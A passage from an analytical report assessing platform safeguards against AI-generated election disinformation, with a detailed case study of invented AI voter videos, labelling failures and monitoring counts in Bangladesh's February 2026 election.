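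Meta's disclosure rule applied worldwide, according to Human Rights Watch, and her objection was not that the rules excluded Bangladesh. But the disclosure rule covered only advertisements, and the deceptive videos that Parkin described were ordinary posts. The network that Meta later removed in Bangladesh had spent almost nothing on advertising, so even perfect enforcement would have barely affected it.

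The rules were also weak within advertising. Disclosure rules work only if the platform identifies which advertisements are political, and Chowdhury's firm, Digitally Right, found that political advertisements on Facebook in Bangladesh were routinely mislabelled or lacked disclaimers and key details. Other campaigning bypasses the advertising system. Factum's *Electoral Platform and Information Integrity Summit of the Global South 2025* (2026), a report on a meeting in Colombo, describes influencers who take benefits or offline payments, and supposedly non-political pages that work for a party.

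Her point applies less to India, where a rule on advertisements matters more than it does in Bangladesh. Political advertising on Google surged in India in early 2024, and the governing BJP was the largest party advertiser on both Google and Meta. The companies also soon went beyond advertising, and by February 2024 Meta, TikTok and Google all required ordinary users to disclose realistic AI-generated content, according to Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024). This answers part of her complaint, but someone who forges a candidate's withdrawal is unlikely to disclose that it is AI-generated.

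### Safe harbour and over-enforcement

In the Context interview, Diya also warned that legal pressure could make platforms remove too much. If a government threatens to withdraw safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post, she said "the platform will inadvertently over-enforce" and take down a lot more content.

Suppose, for illustration, that leaving an unlawful post online costs a company 99 times as much as removing a lawful one. The company then has an incentive to remove any post with more than a 1 per cent chance of being unlawful. At that threshold, up to 99 lawful posts could come down for each unlawful one. People whose lawful posts are removed have no comparable way to penalise the company.

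In India, for example, the government had increased its removal demands, made individuals at the companies liable, and warned that firms which did not comply could lose safe harbour. In April 2023 it amended its Information Technology Rules to allow for a fact-checking unit that could order the removal of content it judged false or misleading about "any business" of the government. The ministry established the unit on 20 March 2024, a month before voting began, but the Supreme Court suspended it until the Bombay High Court could rule on whether it was constitutional.

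The Indian government was already using other powers. In February 2024 X said that Indian executive orders required it to take down specific accounts, most of which belonged to union leaders, journalists covering farmers' protests and other supporters of the farmers, according to Human Rights Watch. The organisation also reports that the authorities pressed companies to leave up posts by government allies that broke the platforms' own rules. Diya's mechanism implies that platforms will remove too much content of all kinds, but in India the pressure was to remove some content and keep other content, depending on whom it helped.

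This complicates demands for more enforcement. Before the same election, 38 civil society organisations asked Meta for ten urgent measures, including a ban on political advertising in the 48 hours before each phase of voting, according to The London Story's *Letter to Meta by 38 CSOs on Indian elections*. Activists elsewhere distrust solutions that rely on the state, because courts and regulators may be hostile to democracy. MediaWell points to the "fake news" laws that have restricted press freedom in Asia and Africa. The two positions are compatible, because a platform can enforce its own published rules more thoroughly without accepting more government orders, but in practice it is hard to separate the two kinds of enforcement. Meta gave India's Election Commission a priority channel for reporting unlawful content, much like the one that Bangladesh's disputed commission had.

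### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, technology companies announced a joint pledge on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference. Twenty companies initially signed it, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), and the number later rose to 27. Signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X.

The text, Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It contains eight commitments, which ran through 2024:

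- develop technology, such as watermarks, to identify AI-made content or prove where content came from
- assess the companies' AI models for election risks
- seek to detect deceptive AI content on their platforms
- seek to address what they detect, with care for satire, art and political expression
- share good practice and tools across the industry
- tell the public how they handle such content
- keep engaging with civil society groups and academics around the world
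- support public education about the risks

The accord did not commit companies to equal effort in different countries. The text describes electoral integrity as a common good that transcends national borders and mentions that AI can help safety teams work in many languages, but it sets no minimum for staff, languages or response times. A company could have kept every commitment while doing most of its work in the United States. The accord was voluntary, and although it notes that cheap fakes can serve the same purposes as deepfakes, all eight commitments concern AI.

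It also would not have covered HeyGen or D-ID, whose software produced two of the three videos in Bangladesh that Parkin described. Neither company appears on the Munich Security Conference's list of signatories.

A year later the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, reviewed what the companies said they had done. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website in September, and a request from the center itself in December. The center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85 per cent of them gave the senator some information, but fewer than half responded each of the other times. On average, the reports addressed about two thirds of the eight commitments. Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

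Some companies gave substantive answers. Google, for example, described a €25 million contribution to fact-checking and other work on media literacy. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific action. The center accepted all these accounts without checking them because the accord provided for no audit or common measures. Its scores therefore reflect how well companies reported, not whether voters in Dhaka received the same protection as voters in Denver.

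### Reviews of the 2024 elections

Van Damme, writing for CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, concludes that the widely feared "deepfake election" did not happen, and that cheap fakes, manipulated narratives and coordinated inauthentic behaviour remained the most common threats across the Global South. In Namibia, for example, cheap fakes cast doubt on whether Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, who became the country's first female president, was fit for office.

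Other reviews reached similar conclusions. *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections* (Asplund, Bicu and colleagues, 2025), published by the intergovernmental body International IDEA, found false or misleading information that undermined political actors or the electoral process in 43 of 74 national elections. Campaigns used AI mostly for satire, and it disrupted elections less than feared. According to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2024), an Indian tipline for suspected fakes received fewer deepfakes than altered videos with synthetic soundtracks, along with many cheap fakes. APC (2025), an international internet rights network, describes AI use in recent African elections as relatively low.

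The numbers behind this conclusion are less solid than the conclusion. Van Damme cites a count by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, of 215 cases of deepfake disinformation in 50 countries (elsewhere in the report the figure is 251). Not all of these can have been disinformation, because the breakdown includes beneficial uses such as outreach to voters. India and the United States had 30 cases each. A fifth of the countries had none, and Van Damme suggests that thin press coverage may be one reason. The count is therefore likely to be lowest where press coverage is thinnest, including in some of the countries Diya was most concerned about.

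Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified. That is close to the share Fact Watch found in Bangladesh, but Meta was assessing itself. Van Damme notes that the other platforms published no full account.

These findings fit Diya's February 2024 prediction that cheap fakes would matter more than deepfakes. They are not wholly independent of her, because Van Damme cites her essay and endorses its proposal for rules based on harm. They support her claim that platforms were unready less strongly, because Van Damme lists the companies' preparations among the things that may have limited deepfakes, along with public awareness and the work of civil society groups. Van Damme also cites the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who argue that demand for false stories limits their spread more than supply does. If so,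 fakes that are cheaper to make would change little, however well the platforms prepared. None of the reviews can distinguish between these explanations.

### Fact-checking since 2025

The largest change in company policy came after the election year. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company had been "censoring" too much and would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections and Meta publishes one only if contributors with different political views agree on it. The decision ended contracts with ten American partners but left similar arrangements in about 119 countries unchanged, according to Poynter (2025). Asplund and colleagues' statement that Facebook and Instagram "have removed fact-checkers" is therefore true only of the United States.

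American users thus lost a safeguard that users in many poorer countries kept, which fits poorly with a simple picture of Western privilege. Critics Mohan, Jahin and Mahmood (2025) saw a different inequality. In *How Zuckerberg Reminded Everyone That Meta Doesn’t Care about the Global Majority*, they argued that Meta had designed both systems in response to American politics and would probably export the new one. They feared that ethnic or religious majorities would dominate the notes, citing the example of Bengalis and indigenous people in Bangladesh's Chittagong Hill Tracts. They conceded that no study had shown either system to work better, particularly in the Global Majority.

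Their prediction began to come true in September 2026, when Meta started testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists Mexico, Argentina, El Salvador and Venezuela among them. According to *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026), the public cannot see the notes during the test, and Meta is keeping its fact-checkers. But Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts. According to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes. A network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations made a similar request.

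Meta defends Community Notes by pointing to their scale. After a year and a half in the United States, the programme had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and over 200 million people saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and doesn't show whether the notes work. Meta told Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the American fact-checking programme. Indicator's analysis of debunked Instagram posts suggests that the notes tend to address different claims from those that professionals check. In an election, which claims are corrected matters more than how many, because a false notice that a candidate has withdrawn needs a correction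 before the polls close, and a note can appear only after people who disagree about politics agree about the notice.

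## The February 2026 election in Bangladesh as a test of her warnings

Student-led protests forced Sheikh Hasina from office in the summer of 2024, and she fled to India. An interim government under Muhammad Yunus ran the country until the election of 12 February 2026, which Hasina's Awami League could not contest. The main rivals were two former allies, the BNP and Jamaat-e-Islami, the country's largest Islamist party. Jamaat had a seat-sharing deal with the National Citizen Party (NCP), which some of the protest leaders had founded. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026) calls the election the first genuinely competitive one since 2008. Online deception therefore had a better chance of changing the result than in January 2024, when the winner was never in doubt.

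Faking a video of a voter had also become much easier. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which turns a written description into a short video with speech. The forgers of 2024 had needed a photograph of a real candidate, but Veo 3 could invent a person, their voice and a setting such as a market stall.

Diya seems to have made no public comment on AI content in this campaign. Her institute published a paper, "Hijacking the Vote", on 5 February, but according to Rabbi (2026), in *Bangladesh needs stronger digital ecosystem for a fair election, says TGI*, it dealt with weaknesses in the national identity database, the postal voting app and the systems for reporting results. The election can therefore test only what she said in 2023 and 2024.

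### Invented voters and missing labels

The first wave of AI-made campaign videos came eight months before the vote. Toma (2025), in *GenAI Storms Bangladesh’s Pre-Election Campaigns*, collected 70 different ones that appeared in her Facebook feed between 18 and 28 June 2025 and had more than 23 million views in total. In a typical clip, an interviewer stops a rickshaw puller or a fruit seller in the street and asks who he will vote for. In another, a woman with vermilion in the parting of her hair, a sign that she is a married Hindu, says she will vote for Jamaat.

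Jamaat's supporters appear to have started the trend, and supporters of the BNP, the NCP and the Awami League soon copied it. One of the main pages, Jamaat Shibir Supporters, confirmed it used Veo 3. Jamaat's head of publicity said supporters had acted on their own, but that the party planned to make more organised use of AI. Since Toma's sample came from one person's feed, it cannot show which side made the most videos.

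Most of these clips did not imitate a specific person. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Toma she thought they were more dangerous than malicious deepfakes "because we're often less on guard". That is a reasonable guess, but nobody in Bangladesh has tested it.

Dismislab looked again in January 2026. For *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Abrar and Islam picked 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI videos and kept the AI-made videos from everything these posted from 1 to 15 January. They did the same for the linked YouTube and TikTok accounts, which brought the total to just over 800 uploads. One sign that a video was AI-made was a cut to a new scene every eight seconds, the usual length of a Veo clip. Abrar and Islam describe no forensic test for the full set.

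| Platform | Videos without an AI label, June 2025 | Videos without an AI label, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 70 of 70 | about 346 of 576 (60%) |
| TikTok | 9 of 26 | 50 of 50 |
| YouTube | not checked | 171 of 181 (94%) |

About 70 per cent of the January uploads had no label, although all three companies require disclosure of realistic AI video. Facebook seems to have improved since June, perhaps because its software could by then recognise the new clips, but the two samples differ. TikTok's result rests on two accounts, so its labelling may be better than the result suggests.

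Even when a video was labelled, viewers did not always see the label. Abrar and Islam found that Facebook's "AI info" notice appeared in the main app but not on the website or in Facebook Lite, a version for cheap phones and slow connections. They cite an investigation by Mozilla and AI Forensics that found the same gap in TikTok Lite.

### Uttorbongo Television

The best-documented source of invented voters was a Facebook page called Uttorbongo Television. It began in October 2021 as "Human Help" and had two more names before it presented itself as a television channel in July 2022. Seven administrators ran it from Bangladesh. In mid-December 2025, just after the Election Commission announced the election date, the page began posting AI-generated interviews in support of Jamaat. The Daily Star reports that Dismislab identified 35 of them.

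The most popular video, a 28-second clip of a fruit seller criticising the BNP, had more than 8 million views by January. In another, which passed 1.6 million views, a man presented as a Hindu said that "we Hindus" would vote for Jamaat's symbol, the scales. A third showed a woman with one arm who accused BNP leaders of taking money from her for a disability card and then threatening her. Her face closely resembled that of Rikta, a garment worker who lost an arm when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013. Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* reported that the third clip had nearly one million views and 21,000 shares after eight days.

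Dismislab's investigators first looked for visible mistakes, such as shop signs in letters that resembled Bengali but formed no words, and skin folds that changed shape mid-sentence. They then ran clips through DeepFake-O-Meter, a free set of detectors from the University at Buffalo, and through Google's SynthID, which found its watermark in both sound and picture. The watermark is the strongest of these signs because it works in any language.

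Uttorbongo Television also drew most of the responses in a separate count by The Daily Star's reporters. Bubun and Ayon (2026), in *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters*, recorded 97 AI-made items on Facebook, which drew 1.6 million likes, comments and shares within a day of posting. The page had posted 14 of the items and received over 1.06 million of those responses. It told the reporters that it had no political ties and that the responses came from real people. Bubun and Ayon rejected the second claim because many comments looked automated to them, but they describe no test for this.

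Nobody has shown that Jamaat controlled the page, whereas Meta traced the 2024 network to people associated with the Awami League. The administrator of another group of AI pages told Abrar and Islam that he wanted an Islamic party in power and that the pages also earned some income, so conviction and advertising revenue may be enough to explain this page.

Forgers also continued to imitate real people. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) describes AI-made videos of Khaleda Zia walking when she was known to be seriously ill, and pictures of her son Tarique Rahman with children at events he never attended.

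### What the monitors counted

Several groups counted harmful content around the election, but they counted different things. Bubun and Ayon followed a watchlist of 615 Facebook pages, profiles and groups they already suspected. Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026) republished a wider count of disinformation that Bubun and Ayon's newspaper had made from the same watchlist. Raso, in *2026 election misinformation trends*, pooled the published work of nine fact-checking groups, including Rumor Scanner, which also publishes its own totals. Build Up's *Understanding Harmful Digital Narratives and Behaviours ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections* (2026) sorted posts from Facebook, TikTok and X by theme and type of harm.

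| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubun and Ayon | 14 December to 14 January | AI content on a Facebook watchlist | 97 items |
| Dawn | mid-December to mid-January | Disinformation on the same watchlist | 220 items: 58 AI-made, 75 with forged documents or invented quotations |
| Raso | 11 December to 20 February | Election falsehoods debunked by nine groups | 528 cases, about 12% AI-made |
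| Rumor Scanner | all of 2025 | Misinformation it debunked | 4,195 cases: 2,281 political, 309 on the election |
| EU Election Observation Mission | the campaign | AI-made political videos | 173 videos with 23 to 28 million views |
| Build Up | 1 August to 28 February | Political posts, sorted by theme and harm | 499,000 posts: 8% hate speech, 7% false or misleading |

Like Fact Watch's figures for 2024, the fact-checkers' totals reflect what each group chose to debunk and how many staff it had, not how common falsehoods were. Each claim counts once, however many people saw it. The groups also don't count ordinary posts, so their totals can't show what share of posts were false. Rumor Scanner's total rose by 30 per cent in 2025, but the group had also begun intensive election monitoring that January, according to its *Battling Disinformation*.

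Invented voters are especially likely to be missing from these counts, because a fictional fruit seller who says he prefers Jamaat has made no factual claim to refute. Abrar and Islam found 576 AI videos on 21 Facebook pages in 15 days, whereas the nine fact-checking groups together debunked 150 AI-made items of political misinformation in 72 days.

Build Up's figures come closer to measuring prevalence, since it sorted everything it collected. Hate speech was the most common harm, at roughly 40,000 posts. Much of it labelled opponents "terrorists" or *razakar*, the word for those who collaborated with Pakistan in the 1971 war, and the rest targeted religious minorities. But the collection covered posts about politics, so the 8 per cent does not apply to everything Bangladeshis saw on Facebook. Build Up also gives no total for AI-made posts to compare with that figure.

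The Election Commission reported by far the largest number. Officials said they had found 86,000 pieces of AI-generated misinformation by 2 February with a monitoring tool from the United Nations Development Programme, according to DigiBangla Tech's *EC Detects 86,000 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls*. They did not explain how the tool distinguished AI-generated content from other content, so the figure may be inflated in the way Diya had warned of in 2024, and it cannot be used as evidence of how much AI content there was.

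### Minorities, women and claims from India

Activate Rights, a Bangladeshi nonprofit, studied material from 11 December to 16 February. IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a Daily Star article about the study, describes two main uses of AI. One was to make explicit images of women candidates. The other was to invent members of minorities who said they were in danger or warned that people would be sent to India unless they voted for Jamaat. The summary gives no counts for either, but other monitors found similar material. Bubun and Ayon documented invented Hindu voters on pro-Jamaat pages and faked scenes of women politicians in compromising situations with men on pro-Awami League pages.

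Sexual fakes may do harm without changing any votes. Only 4 per cent of candidates were women, and the EU Election Observation Mission lists digital harassment among the factors that deterred women. It found that only one activist had filed a complaint about online abuse, because few women trusted the police to investigate. Build Up classed about 4,000 posts as gendered abuse, some of it AI-made.

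Much of the disinformation reportedly came from outside the country. The Star's *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election* (2026) cites the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank, which tracked more than 700,000 posts on X that alleged a "Hindu genocide" in Bangladesh between August 2024 and January 2026. Its head, Raqib Naik, described the posts as coordinated Indian disinformation. Bangladeshi police said that only 12 per cent of 645 incidents involving minorities in 2025 had a sectarian motive. That is still about 77 incidents, and the police were not a disinterested source. Few Bangladeshis use X, so many of the posts may have been aimed at readers in India and elsewhere.

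### The authorities and the platforms

Bangladesh had rules on AI in this election. An amendment to the main election law, Article 73A, bans false or misleading content, including AI-made content, that is intended to harm candidates or influence the result. The code of conduct for parties and candidates also forbids the use of AI "with dishonest intent". An Election Commission spokesman told Abrar and Islam that this mainly means spreading false information, so parties and candidates may still use AI to campaign.

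It is hard to tell whether these rules cover an invented voter, because the person is fake but real voters hold the same opinion. Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, thought the law was unclear and wanted the commission to require labels. The code also covers only parties, candidates and people acting for them. Whoever runs a page like Uttorbongo Television can deny acting for a party or candidate, and someone then has to prove the connection.

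Enforcement was weak in any case. By mid-January the authorities had set up a hotline and four email addresses, but Prothom Alo found no report of action against anyone. A video of a fake army officer asking for votes was still online four days after the army had warned the public about such clips. The committees responsible for Article 73A lacked the technical means to enforce it, according to the EU observers, and the law placed no duties on the platforms.

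TikTok did the most publicly of the companies. It was the only one with a formal agreement with the Election Commission, and it opened an election information centre in its app. But it labelled none of the 50 AI videos that Abrar and Islam checked there, which shows that announced safeguards can be poor evidence of actual protection. Google offered nothing specific to Bangladesh. Meta, which has more than 73 million users in the country, had no dedicated election centre when the campaign began. It worked with three fact-checking organisations and otherwise responded to takedown orders.

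The most serious accusation against Meta concerns violence. On 18 December 2025, mobs attacked and burned the offices of The Daily Star and Prothom Alo, trapping at least 29 journalists and putting their lives in danger. Threats against both newspapers had circulated on social media for months. The Daily Star and Dismislab concluded that the online incitement was directly linked to the attacks, though The Daily Star was investigating an attack on itself. Amnesty International reports that the Bangladeshi authorities had complained to Meta about delays in acting on calls for violence, but Amnesty did not measure how long Meta took.

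Amnesty wrote to Meta on 10 February, two days before the vote, to ask how it was assessing the risks to minorities and how many moderators it had for Bengali. Meta could hardly have changed its preparations by then. It replied that it could not answer within the two weeks Amnesty had allowed, and Amnesty still had no fuller answer when it published its concerns on 16 March.

The EU observers found the vote "credible and competently managed" but criticised the online campaign. They said partisan accounts had flooded it with "information pollution", and that the platforms had been slow to respond and seemed ill-prepared. The observers found more than 100 Facebook groups called "Protect Our Sisters" that shared identical invented stories about Hindu and Christian men preying on Muslim women. They judged about 95 per cent of a sample of 170 posts from these groups to be hate speech, but Facebook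 did not remove the groups.

### How her claims held up

This is better evidence for Diya's complaint about safeguards than anything from Bangladesh in 2024. The observers also found that automated moderation struggled with slang that mixes Bengali and English, as her institute had reported. But they did not compare Bangladesh with a Western country, and nobody has shown that Facebook labels AI videos more reliably in a country such as Germany. The nearest comparison is with India, where Meta set up an operations centre for the 2024 election. The missing labels in Lite apps suggest one way a worldwide rule can protect poorer users less, though people who used Facebook's ordinary website did not see the label either.

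Her institute's study of the 2024 campaign found that advertising was trivial, but in 2026 it was not, so her point about advertising rules needs some revision. The observers estimate that between 1 January and election day, pages spent about €332,500 on Meta advertisements promoting the BNP and €225,200 on those promoting Jamaat. Yet the BNP, which had more advertising, drew 13 million views, compared with 129 million for Jamaat and the NCP together. The observers attribute that lead to a well-organised network of influencers and imitation news pages. Rules on paid advertisements would have missed most of this activity, as she had said they would.

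Fact-checkers again debunked more cheap fakes than AI fakes. More than half of Raso's 528 cases were picture cards imitating real news outlets. But the AI share had risen from about 2 per cent in 2024 to about 12 per cent. In the last 48 hours before the vote, when false claims peaked, forgers mostly went back to old videos and fake news cards. In *Night of rumours*, Rahman describes a wave of invented withdrawals that night and identifies only one as an AI video.

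So her prediction still holds for debunked falsehoods, but part of her reasoning is out of date. She had argued that cheap fakes would dominate because they took less skill and computing power, and Veo 3 removed much of that difference. The invented voters also expose a weakness in her proposal that rules should depend on harm instead of technology. A moderator looking for harm may find none in a video of an old man saying he will vote for the BNP. The problem is that the man does not exist, and only a rule about AI, or at least about fabrication, addresses that.

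Her greatest worry, that politicians would dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes, remains untested. None of the monitors documents a politician who succeeded in doing this. Build Up found 13,600 posts that used accusations of "fake news" or propaganda to discredit opponents, which fits the climate she described, but it did not check how many of the accusations were false. The documented denials were truthful. Ataur Rahman Khan Angur, an independent candidate in Narayanganj-2, rejected an AI video that showed him withdrawing. A candidate can rebut that kind of fake simply by appearing on camera.

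### Views and votes

The videos had tens of millions of views, which is evidence that they circulated but not that they changed anyone's mind. A view may come from someone abroad, a repeat viewer or an opponent who finds the clip ridiculous. Comments such as "Thank you uncle" under a video of an invented voter suggest that some people were fooled, but other commenters recognized the AI, and some of the comments may have been automated.

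Pro-Jamaat pages drew about 90 per cent of the engagement with disinformation that Dawn reports, and more than half of the AI videos that the EU observers found promoted Jamaat. But the BNP won 209 of the 299 seats and the Jamaat-led alliance 77, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bangladesh's 2026 Election and the Prospects for Democratic Renewal*. Online reach alone therefore did not decide the election. Jamaat might still have done worse without the videos, so the result does not show whether they had an effect.

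False claims could most plausibly have affected the result where the margin was small and the claim appeared late. Dismislab counted 22 constituencies in which fewer than 5,000 votes separated the winner from the runner-up. A convincing fake announcement on the last night before the vote that a candidate had withdrawn could have affected the result in any of them, but no study has yet linked a particular fake to the result in any constituency.
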